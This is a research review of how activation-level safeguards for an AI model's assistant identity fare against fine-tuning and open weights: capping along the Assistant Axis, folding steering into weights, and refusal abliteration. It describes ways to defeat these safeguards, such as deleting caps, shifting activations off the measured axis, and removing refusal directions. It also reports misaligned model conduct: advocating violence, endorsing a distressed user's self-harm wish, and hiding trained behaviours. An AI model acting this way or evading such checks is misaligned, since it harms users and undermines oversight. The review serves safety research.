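# Do activation-level safeguards for a language model's identity survive adversarial fine-tuning and open weights?

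## What the safeguards act on and what an attacker can change

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer, unless a user asks for something else, as one particular character, a helpful AI assistant that describes itself as an AI, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers can find traces of this character in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. Activation-level safeguards either read these numbers for signs that the model is leaving its character or change them to bring it back. They are best suited to a model that the developer hosts and controls. Few experiments have directly tested how much protection they give once an attacker can retrain the model or has a copy of it.

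### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation, so it computes nearly 250,000 of these numbers for every token.

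Researchers search these lists for directions. A direction is a fixed list of the same length that tracks a trait or a concept, and researchers usually find one by contrast. For a persona vector, which is a direction that tracks a character trait, they prompt the model to show the trait and then to show the opposite, average the activations over each set of responses, and subtract one average from the other (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nadaf made the comparison stricter by holding the words constant. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that presented the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that presented the same speaker as careful, so any difference in the activations had to come from who was supposedly speaking.

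The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how strongly the trait is present. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers. Let the activation be h = (2, 1, 2), and let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be a direction, of length 1, that tracks how assistant-like the model is. Then

p = ⟨h, v⟩ = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (2 × 0) = 2.0

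A different token with the activation (1, −1, 2) has a projection of −0.2, so the model is much further from its usual character at that token. The third number is 2 in both cases and doesn't affect either projection, because a projection ignores whatever lies at right angles to its direction. A projection therefore takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but a model can also change a great deal without changing it.

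All four kinds of safeguard build on this measurement. Steering changes activations along a direction to change behaviour. For example, adding 1.5 times v to the first activation above raises its projection from 2.0 to 3.5. Activation capping intervenes only when the projection leaves a set range, so a floor of 1 would leave the first activation alone and raise the second's projection from −0.2 to 1. Monitoring reads activations without changing them. It either compares a projection with a threshold or feeds the activation to a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as harmfulness. Data screening applies the measurement before training to flag examples whose activations suggest that they would push the model's character in an unwanted direction.

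### The identity at stake

After its first, very large round of training on text, a language model has no fixed character and continues any text it is given in whatever voice fits. Post-training, the later stages that turn this model into a product, teaches it to answer as the assistant. Lambert divides those stages into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which shapes style and manner; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

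In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked three open models along the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. They concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. Even without an attacker, models drifted in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or when pressed to reflect on their own workings.

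Identity in this sense is narrower than good behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told unmodified models to act as a lawyer, the models typically took on the job but still introduced themselves as language models. A model that has lost the assistant identity claims to be the lawyer. Refusal, honesty and style are separate properties. A model can give dangerous instructions in the assistant's usual courteous voice, or refuse to help with a bomb while playing a pirate. Research on tampering mostly measures refusal. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test suite of this kind, scores a tampered model by how fully and convincingly it complies with harmful requests, so its scores are only indirect evidence about identity.

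### Three levels of access

The ways an attacker can tamper with a safeguard depend on which parts of the system the attacker controls. In the table, "provider" means the company that hosts the model, which is often also its developer.

| What the attacker has | Who runs the training | Who runs the model | Who can switch a safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The developer | The provider | The provider |
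| Fine-tuning on the attacker's data | The provider, on examples the attacker supplies | The provider | The provider |
| The weights | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker |

An attacker who can only send prompts can try to talk the model into another character, but every steering, capping or monitoring step still runs on the provider's machines. The most direct evidence for activation capping comes from this situation.

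Fine-tuning access is harder to defend. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them and hosts it. The provider can keep all the safeguards on, and can also screen the uploaded data, constrain the training run, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. But an attacker's training data can look harmless. The same paper cites earlier work in which adversarially crafted examples passed a provider's data moderation and still produced a harmful model.

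OpenAI is closing this route. Its *Deprecations* page records a notice of 7 May 2026 to users of its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and a customer's post in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives 6 January 2027 as the last day existing active customers can start new training jobs. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

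When a developer publishes a model's weights, which are its learned parameters, anyone can run, edit or retrain the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such users can trivially disable safety tools external to the model. They mean input and output filters, but the same is true of a cap or a monitor, which is a few lines in the program that runs the model. Whoever runs the program can delete those lines. The developer also cannot add an improved monitor to copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version after an April 2025 update made it excessively flattering, but it cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month.

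An attacker's access depends on how they use the model, though, even when its weights are open. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company controls only their prompts, and the host could apply a cap just as a closed provider would. The table's last row describes people who run their own copy.

Those copies are now strong. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for the top open model, GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap for Chinese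 models may grow to nine months.

Safety experiments use much smaller models than today's leading ones, which have a trillion or more parameters. Lu and colleagues used models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and Nadaf used one with 14 billion.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and abliteration

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on example prompts and responses, adjusting its weights to make such responses more likely. Because the model's activations depend on its weights, they shift too. The ordinary training objective does not reward the model for keeping the assistant direction in place.

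Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs much less. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small add-on, so that the model computes with W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a scaling constant. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the smallest add-on has about 3 million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* suggests that an attack using LoRA need not be weaker than one using full fine-tuning. In its experiments, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning even the smallest add-on did as well.

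Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer express one direction, usually the direction behind refusal, without training the model to imitate new behaviour. In the toy example, removing v from h = (2, 1, 2) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose projection onto v is zero. After the edit, that projection would be zero for every input. Hossain and colleagues name LoRA and abliteration as methods that have made tampering easy.

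Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it to. Training on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, defenders can only aim to make removing them laborious. Tamper-resistant training pursues this aim by trying to build safeguards that persist after someone else retrains the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), technical protections for open-weight models as a whole "remain immature".

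### Emergent misalignment

Lost refusals would be a limited problem for identity, but emergent misalignment is a larger one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour caused by fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the misaligned content fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning and the increase is not merely the result of lost ability. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice meets this definition if it also starts recommending fraud to people who ask about money, but not if it only gives more bad medical advice.

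Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to suggest violence and advocate the eradication of humanity in response to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so the model must have picked up something about the intent behind the code.

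The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports higher rates for three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On prompts outside the training subject, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their responses were misaligned, respectively, with 1,344 responses per model. The rates also depend on the choice of judge and threshold, so comparing them between papers means little.

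The best evidence that this is a change of character rather than an erosion of safety training comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the bad-advice fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. They also found a direction they call the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misalignment, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy".

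Researchers still dispute why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Domingues and colleagues list three explanations: a latent misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent that the data implies, and properties of the training process itself. Nadaf's results favour a persona that predates the fine-tuning, though they come from one model of modest size. In that Qwen model, before any fine-tuning, the persona directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. A monitor on a persona direction tracks the cause if the persona explanation is correct, but may track only a side effect if it is not.

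Training on insecure code can make a model misaligned, but Wang and colleagues removed this misalignment by fine-tuning on only about 200 harmless examples. A provider can do the same for a model it hosts, but an attacker who wanted the misaligned model has no reason to.

### What it means for a safeguard to survive

The word "survive" covers three questions, and a safeguard can pass one and fail another.

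Whether a safeguard still runs depends on who controls the program, and the table above answers the question in almost every case. The exception is a safeguard that the developer has built into the weights, which an attacker cannot switch off and has to remove by further training or by editing the weights.

After fine-tuning, a safeguard can still run as designed but read or act on a direction that no longer tracks the assistant character. In the toy model, the assistant direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If (0, 0.6, 0.8) tracks the character after fine-tuning instead, an activation of (2, 1, −2) projects to −1.0 on the new direction but still projects to 2.0 on v. A monitor that uses v therefore raises no alarm, and a cap with a floor of 1 does nothing. How far real fine-tuning moves a direction is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between routine training and training designed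 to evade the measurement.

Projections are a means of preserving the model's behaviour, but either can hold without the other. A model might stay close to the assistant on every measurement and still give harmful help. Someone who deletes the cap from an otherwise untouched open-weight model gets back the assistant that post-training produced. That assistant is only loosely tethered to its persona, but in most ordinary conversations the person would notice no difference.

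## Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping is the safeguard that acts most directly on a model's identity. Lu and colleagues designed it to keep a model in its assistant character when a user's prompts or a long conversation would otherwise pull it out. They tested it against both pressures, but not on a model fine-tuned to misbehave. The evidence on such models consists of one preliminary trial of the cap and several fuller studies of related activation directions.

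### Computing the axis

To find a direction for being the assistant, the researchers needed many examples of a model being something else. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle, ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. (A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message.) They also collected 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, answered every question under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each model.

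Another language model then graded how far each response was in character. A fully role-playing response didn't mention being an AI, while a partly role-playing one mentioned it but showed some of the role's attributes. The researchers discarded responses that ignored the role. For each role and grade, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of the remaining responses to get one vector, for a total of between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

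The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to see how these characters differ. The first component had much the same meaning in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers also recorded each model answering the same questions without playing a character. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, this default assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first component but far from the ends of the next nine.

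The Assistant Axis has a simpler definition than the first component, though the two point in similar directions. At each layer, it is

v = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of all fully role-playing vectors),

which the capping rule below needs rescaled to length 1. Lu and colleagues recommend this version for other models because nothing guarantees that the first component will track the assistant everywhere.

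By this definition, the axis measures how far a model is from its default character, not how good the character it is playing is. Angel and demon personas lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Steering and persona drift

A direction can separate two sets of activations without influencing behaviour, so Lu and colleagues tested the axis by steering the models along it. They used 50 roles, like the lawyer's, that models normally take on while still introducing themselves as an AI. When they steered Qwen away from the assistant and asked it, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma's were more often nonhuman and Qwen's more often human. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. These experiments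 test identity directly, and they are the best reason to think the axis has something to do with it.

The researchers also tested persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request and then make that request. Across 1,100 of these jailbreaks in 44 categories of harm, the unmodified models gave harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. For the same kind of question without a character, the rate was between 0.5% and 4.5%. Steering the models towards the assistant substantially reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks, mostly without outright refusals. For example, when playing an eco-extremist, Llama suggested vandalism without steering and organising boycotts with it.

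Lu and colleagues measured persona drift, their term for drift that occurs without a jailbreak. They had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The projection onto the Assistant Axis stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

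A model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message predicted where the model's next response would fall quite well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but hardly predicted how far it would move from the previous response (R² of 0.10). Practical requests can therefore bring a model back toward the assistant end. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information when the user began asking for ordinary explanations. Its projection rose into the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

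*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes what may be the same process in finer detail. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. Role-played characters keep a core of assistant features and add an "immersive state". This state sometimes also appears when a user expresses strong emotion to the default assistant, immediately in Gemma and over several turns in Llama.

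The link between drift and harm is moderate. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave models various roles in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The correlation between the first-turn projection and the rate of harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful responses, while those far from it sometimes did, depending on the role.

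### The capping rule

Steering every token towards the assistant risks damaging responses that had nothing wrong with them. Capping leaves an activation alone unless its projection is too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis at that layer and τ (tau) is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation stays the same. If it is below τ, the minimum is the shortfall as a negative number, and subtracting it adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

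In an example with invented numbers, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), τ = 10 and the activation is (4, 2, 5). The projection is (4 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.8) = 4, so the shortfall is 6. The rule adds 6 × v and produces (7.6, 6.8, 5), whose projection is 10. The third number stays at 5 because the cap doesn't change components at right angles to the axis.

Lu and colleagues chose the threshold τ from the projections of their 912,000 recorded responses, both role-playing and default. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. They report that this value is also close to the default assistant's average projection. If so, many ordinary responses must fall below it, and the cap adjusts those as well.

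Capping had to cover several neighbouring layers at once to have a useful effect. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

### Results and limits

With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Performance barely changed on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers included the emotional intelligence benchmark because they suspected capping might weaken a model's softer skills.

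A 60% reduction from the original success rates of 65% to 88% would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of attacks succeeding. The researchers also chose the best of many settings based on results on this kind of jailbreak, so the 60% figure may slightly overstate the method's effect.

The number measures harm rather than whether the model keeps its identity. When Lu and colleagues replayed the insider-trading conversation with the cap on, Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, but it steered the user to legal alternatives or refused. Capping also helped in conversations that had gone wrong without any jailbreak. Uncapped Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap on, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and Llama recognised the signs of serious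 distress. However, these are individual cases, and the replayed user messages stayed the same even when the model's answers changed.

Lu and colleagues note that they tested no frontier models and none that used step-by-step reasoning, that simulated users may not behave like real ones, and that 275 roles can't cover every character a model might play. They also think that a single linear direction probably misses part of the assistant persona, and that some of the persona is probably encoded in the weights without showing up explicitly in the activations. Capping is a promising partial defence for a hosted model attacked only through prompts, but the parts of the persona that one direction misses matter more once an attacker can change the weights.

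### Why fine-tuning can leave the cap idle

The cap is code that runs alongside the model, so anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, unless the developer wrote an equivalent change into the weights before release. They can also compute the axis and steer the model away from the Assistant, towards the invented identities described above.

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can't switch the cap off. But the provider measured v and τ on the original model, and fine-tuning can change the activations so that the cap never takes effect. The table continues the example with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and τ = 10.

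| Situation | Activation for the unwanted character | Projection | What the cap does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (4, 2, 5) | 4 | Raises the projection to 10 |
| Fine-tuning has raised every projection by 8 | (8.8, 8.4, 5) | 12 | Nothing |
| The unwanted character lies along the third number | (7.2, 9.6, 9) | 12 | Nothing |

In the second row, the assistant's projection has also risen by 8, so the unwanted character is as far below the assistant as before, and only the threshold is out of date. A provider who noticed the shift could make the cap work again by raising τ to 18.

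Changing τ does not help in the third row. The character now depends on a number that does not affect the projection onto v, so the cap could raise the projection to any value without changing the character. A real model has many other directions that could encode a character. In ordinary chats, all the components of Lu and colleagues' persona space together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the response, but nothing prevents fine-tuning from using it for something else.

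Fine-tuning might also change the assistant itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses the idea that training on insecure code shifts the assistant towards a darker character, and proposes that this training also makes the model worse at keeping different characters apart. A darker assistant could still introduce itself as an AI and answer in the usual format, so its projection onto the Assistant Axis might stay high while its advice got worse.

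### Where misaligned models move

Most of the evidence on which of these changes happens comes from studies of emergent misalignment, and some of it favours the cap. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning in four models. Only a minority of features shifted. Those for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and bypassing restrictions became stronger, while those for refusal, empathetic language and assistant identity became weaker. A model changed in this way would probably project lower on the Assistant Axis, which would trigger the cap.

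In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupré la Tour reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the activity of one feature more than any other. That feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and text that activates it reads like instructional writing in ChatGPT's default tone. Dupré la Tour named it the "assistant persona" feature.

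Other results suggest that much of an unwanted character can lie off the axis. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found an average cosine similarity of 0.565 between the set of directions behind emergent misalignment and the assistant direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, and blocking only the part that did not overlap with the assistant direction worked equally well. A cap on the Assistant Axis would therefore not affect the part that mattered for this intervention.

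Fine-tuning can also produce misalignment by different routes. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) induced it with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. The direction the add-on learned was almost unrelated to the main misalignment direction they had found, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. The effects further downstream did converge, which is somewhat encouraging for a safeguard that acts in later layers, as the cap does. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that LoRA moved the activations of Qwen2.5 models towards a misalignment-persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it, whether the training code was insecure or secure. Their persona direction came from LoRA-trained models, which probably accounts for part of the contrast.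 Even so, a safeguard calibrated on one kind of fine-tuning may be inaccurate on another.

None of these training runs was designed to keep the assistant projection high, so they show where activations move when an attacker or careless customer trains the model without considering the cap. An attacker who knew about the cap would have a reason to look for the changes listed in the table.

### Trying the cap on misaligned models

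The only direct trial of the cap on misaligned fine-tunes appears in *Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, an undated request for $2,250 on the funding platform Manifund. The applicant applied the caps that Lu and colleagues had published for Qwen 3 32B to intentionally misaligned fine-tunes of that model. Even the most aggressive setting did "not reliably remove misalignment". The request includes examples but no rates, so it is unclear whether capping helped a little or not at all.

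The applicant also doubts that the test was fair, because both the axis and the thresholds came from the original model. The proposed follow-up would use models fine-tuned to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers would compute the axis and thresholds on the same fine-tuned model without the trigger, then add the trigger and test whether capping still works. The negative result is weak evidence, but it agrees with Nadaf's finding that much of the misalignment lies outside the axis.

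### Directions that outlast fine-tuning

A direction from the original model can still work after fine-tuning, though, and the clearest example is a direction for honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each question twice, once when told to report truthfully and once when told to deflect. They took an honesty direction and a threshold from a simple classifier that separated the two sets of activations.

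Like capping, their two steering methods change only tokens whose projections fall below the threshold, but they move those projections further. With a threshold of 10, a cap raises a projection of 4 to 10. One of their methods moves it to a fixed target well inside the honest range. The other reflects it across the threshold, to 16 at the basic setting, and the researchers used a stronger setting. Both methods act on a single layer.

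Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the original model's honesty direction lowered the rate to 24.2% with the fixed target and 20.8% with the reflection. Fine-tuning had also reduced the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2 out of 100, and steering raised it to about 61.

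Honesty recovered much more fully. The researchers measured it with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it believes. The two methods raised the misaligned model's score from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively. The same steering took the original model to 81.2% and 75.5%, so the direction worked almost as well after the fine-tuning as before it. A weakened direction therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining misalignment. A model can sincerely recommend something reckless, and steering it towards honesty would not prevent that.

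Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. They infer this from the fact that steering works, which is weaker evidence than measuring the angle. If the true direction had turned by 45 degrees, a push along the old one would still deliver about 70% of its strength along the new one. Either way, a provider can still use the old vector on this model.

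They also tried a case closer to deliberate resistance. AuditBench is a collection of models that its creators fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and, in the versions used here, trained further not to confess it. An AI investigator found the behaviour in about 42% to 44% of attempts without steering, and in 83% to 91% when it could steer the model with Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction. The creators had trained these models to keep a secret but not to defeat that direction, so we can't tell from this result how well steering would work on models trained to defeat it.

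The nearest comparable result for identity is Dupré la Tour's. Steering the misaligned versions of GPT-4o back up along the assistant-persona feature brought their misalignment scores below 1%, and their responses remained coherent. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the GPT-4o base model, so the direction predates both the assistant and the misalignment. But OpenAI selected it by comparing models before and after the bad-advice training and then testing 1,000 candidates on the misaligned versions. A provider facing an unfamiliar fine-tune would have to choose the direction in advance. The steering also shifted activations by a constant amount at every token, a much heavier intervention than a cap.

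Nadaf had less success at the same stage. Removing the misalignment directions from an already misaligned model as it generated answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval: 17% to 52%). Across these experiments, old directions clearly still have some effect after fine-tuning, but the share of bad behaviour they control varies widely.

Ordinary post-training also leaves the persona directions largely in place. Lu and colleagues ran the finished Gemma model's responses through the base version, which had not been post-trained, and repeated their analysis. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the finished model's. Post-training usually changes a model far more than a customer's fine-tuning does, so small routine updates seem unlikely to change the axis much, although the people who designed the post-training weren't trying to move it.

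### Recalibrating the cap

A provider could update an outdated cap by measuring the axis and threshold again on each fine-tuned model. This is expensive, since Lu and colleagues' procedure uses more than 300,000 responses per model, but a provider could probably use fewer. Remeasuring should also fix the upward shift in the table.

Hostile fine-tuning poses a harder problem. The Assistant Axis points towards whatever the model does by default. If an attacker's data has made the default character malicious, an axis measured again on that model will point towards the malicious character, and the cap will hold the model to it. The provider can avoid this by keeping the original axis, but that axis may no longer track the right thing, just as a probe can go out of date when a model is fine-tuned. The conditionally misaligned models in the Manifund proposal avoid the dilemma because they still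 behave well when they aren't triggered. A provider would first have to establish that a customer's model also behaves well by default, which an axis measured on that model can't show.

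## Steering written into the weights before release

Activation capping runs as separate code, which people who download a model's weights can leave out. A developer can avoid this weakness by editing the weights before release so that the steering happens whenever the model runs, without extra code.

Weights can hold only simple kinds of steering, though, and the cap is not one of them. Even for those kinds, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that ordinary fine-tuning can bring back most of a behaviour an edit had removed, while leaving the edit itself almost unchanged.

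### Folding a direction into a matrix

For each token, a language model keeps a running total of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's entry in an embedding matrix, and every layer adds to it. Its value at a given layer is the activation that steering reads and changes. Each addition has the form Wz, where W is a weight matrix and z is a list of numbers the layer has just computed.

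To remove a direction d of length 1 while the model runs, a program subtracts each activation's component along it:

h ← h − d⟨d, h⟩

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, prove that an edit to the weights does exactly the same thing. If the running total has no component along d when it reaches a layer, only the layer's own contribution can introduce one. Removing that component from the contribution gives

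Wz − d⟨d, Wz⟩ = (W − ddᵀW)z,

where ddᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a list that lies along d. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on z, so the developer can compute it once and save it in place of W. Changing the embedding matrix in the same way means that the total starts without d, and changing every other matrix that adds to the total keeps it that way. This is the edit behind abliteration.

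The developer can also scale a direction instead of removing it, with W′ = W + a·ddᵀW. A value of −1 for a removes the direction, a value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and a positive value strengthens it. Suppose d is the assistant direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a = 0.5. A contribution of (2, 1, 2), whose projection is 2, becomes (2.6, 1.8, 2), whose projection is 3. But a contribution of (1, −1, 2) goes from a projection of −0.2 to −0.3. Scaling multiplies the existing projection, so a positive a can push a model that has left its character even further away.

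*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats removal at run time and removal in the weights as mathematically identical but places them under different threat models, or assumptions about what an attacker controls. Removal in the weights is attractive to a developer who wants to protect an open model, because every copy of the weights includes the change.

### Offsets and caps

The simplest form of steering adds the same vector c to every activation. Glass and colleagues say that weights cannot absorb this offset. A matrix maps the zero vector to zero, but Wz + c equals c when z is zero, so no single matrix can replace both W and c.

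Zhu and Khalili (2026) give a more permissive rule in *WAQS*. They show that steering can fold into a linear layer "precisely when it is affine", meaning that it is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. An offset meets this condition, and the layer can store it in its bias, a fixed list of numbers that layers in many neural networks add after multiplying by a matrix.

Most current open models, however, have no bias term that could hold the vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists the biases in 18 open models. Thirteen of them, including the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, have none. The other five are Qwen2.5 models, which have biases only inside the attention mechanism, too early to add a constant vector to a layer's output. Glass and colleagues are therefore right about most models as developers publish them, though a developer could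 add biases to a new one.

A developer can also approximate an offset. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen refusal with the edit

W′ = W + α·sw̄ᵀ,

where s is a refusal direction, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. Multiplying by z shows that the edit adds s in proportion to the average of the numbers in Wz. It gives roughly the intended push for a typical input, but the push varies from token to token and reverses when that average is negative. It still worked well in practice, raising the refusal rate on harmful requests in all nine safety-trained models that the researchers tried. In Yi-6B-Chat, the rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%.

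The cap fails the affine condition because it changes some activations and not others. An affine map sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their results. Suppose the cap has a floor of 10, and two activations have projections of 4 and 16. The cap raises the 4 to 10 and leaves the 16 alone, so the midpoint of the results has a projection of 13. The midpoint of the original activations has a projection of 10, which the cap doesn't change. An affine map would give 13, so no matrix and bias can reproduce the cap.

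A developer could drop the condition and set every projection to 10. That would be affine, but it would also lower projections that were already above 10. Alternatively, the developer could build the condition into the network with one extra neuron per capped layer, since a common type of neuron computes exactly the "zero or more" operation in the cap's formula. But the neuron would be a recognisable addition to the model, and anyone with the weights could delete it almost as easily as a cap in the surrounding code.

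### Fine-tuning the edited models

Glass and colleagues tested the kinds of steering that can be folded into weights. They edited five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, in two ways. One edit suppressed refusal by removing the refusal direction completely from three Llama models and weakening it by different amounts at different layers in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. The other strengthened a direction for brevity.

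Both edits worked. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. On 300 prompts that asked for a very brief explanation of a broad subject, the average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Strengthening a direction required more care. In early tests, increasing it uniformly across layers made the models produce degenerate text.

The researchers then trained all the weights of the edited models further. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, they used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimated that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 of these examples. For reinforcement learning, they used prompts from an Anthropic dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. Neither kind of training targeted the edits, but both pushed the models slightly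 towards refusing again. Little in either dataset directly opposed short answers.

Their preservation score measures how much of an edit's effect remains after training:

P = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

R is the refusal rate, or the average answer length for the brevity edit. P is 1 if the whole effect of the edit remains and 0 if the behaviour has returned to its original level. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the refusal rate was 97% originally, 8% after the edit and 63% after supervised fine-tuning, so P = (97 − 63) / (97 − 8) = 0.38.

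| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | P, supervised | P, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
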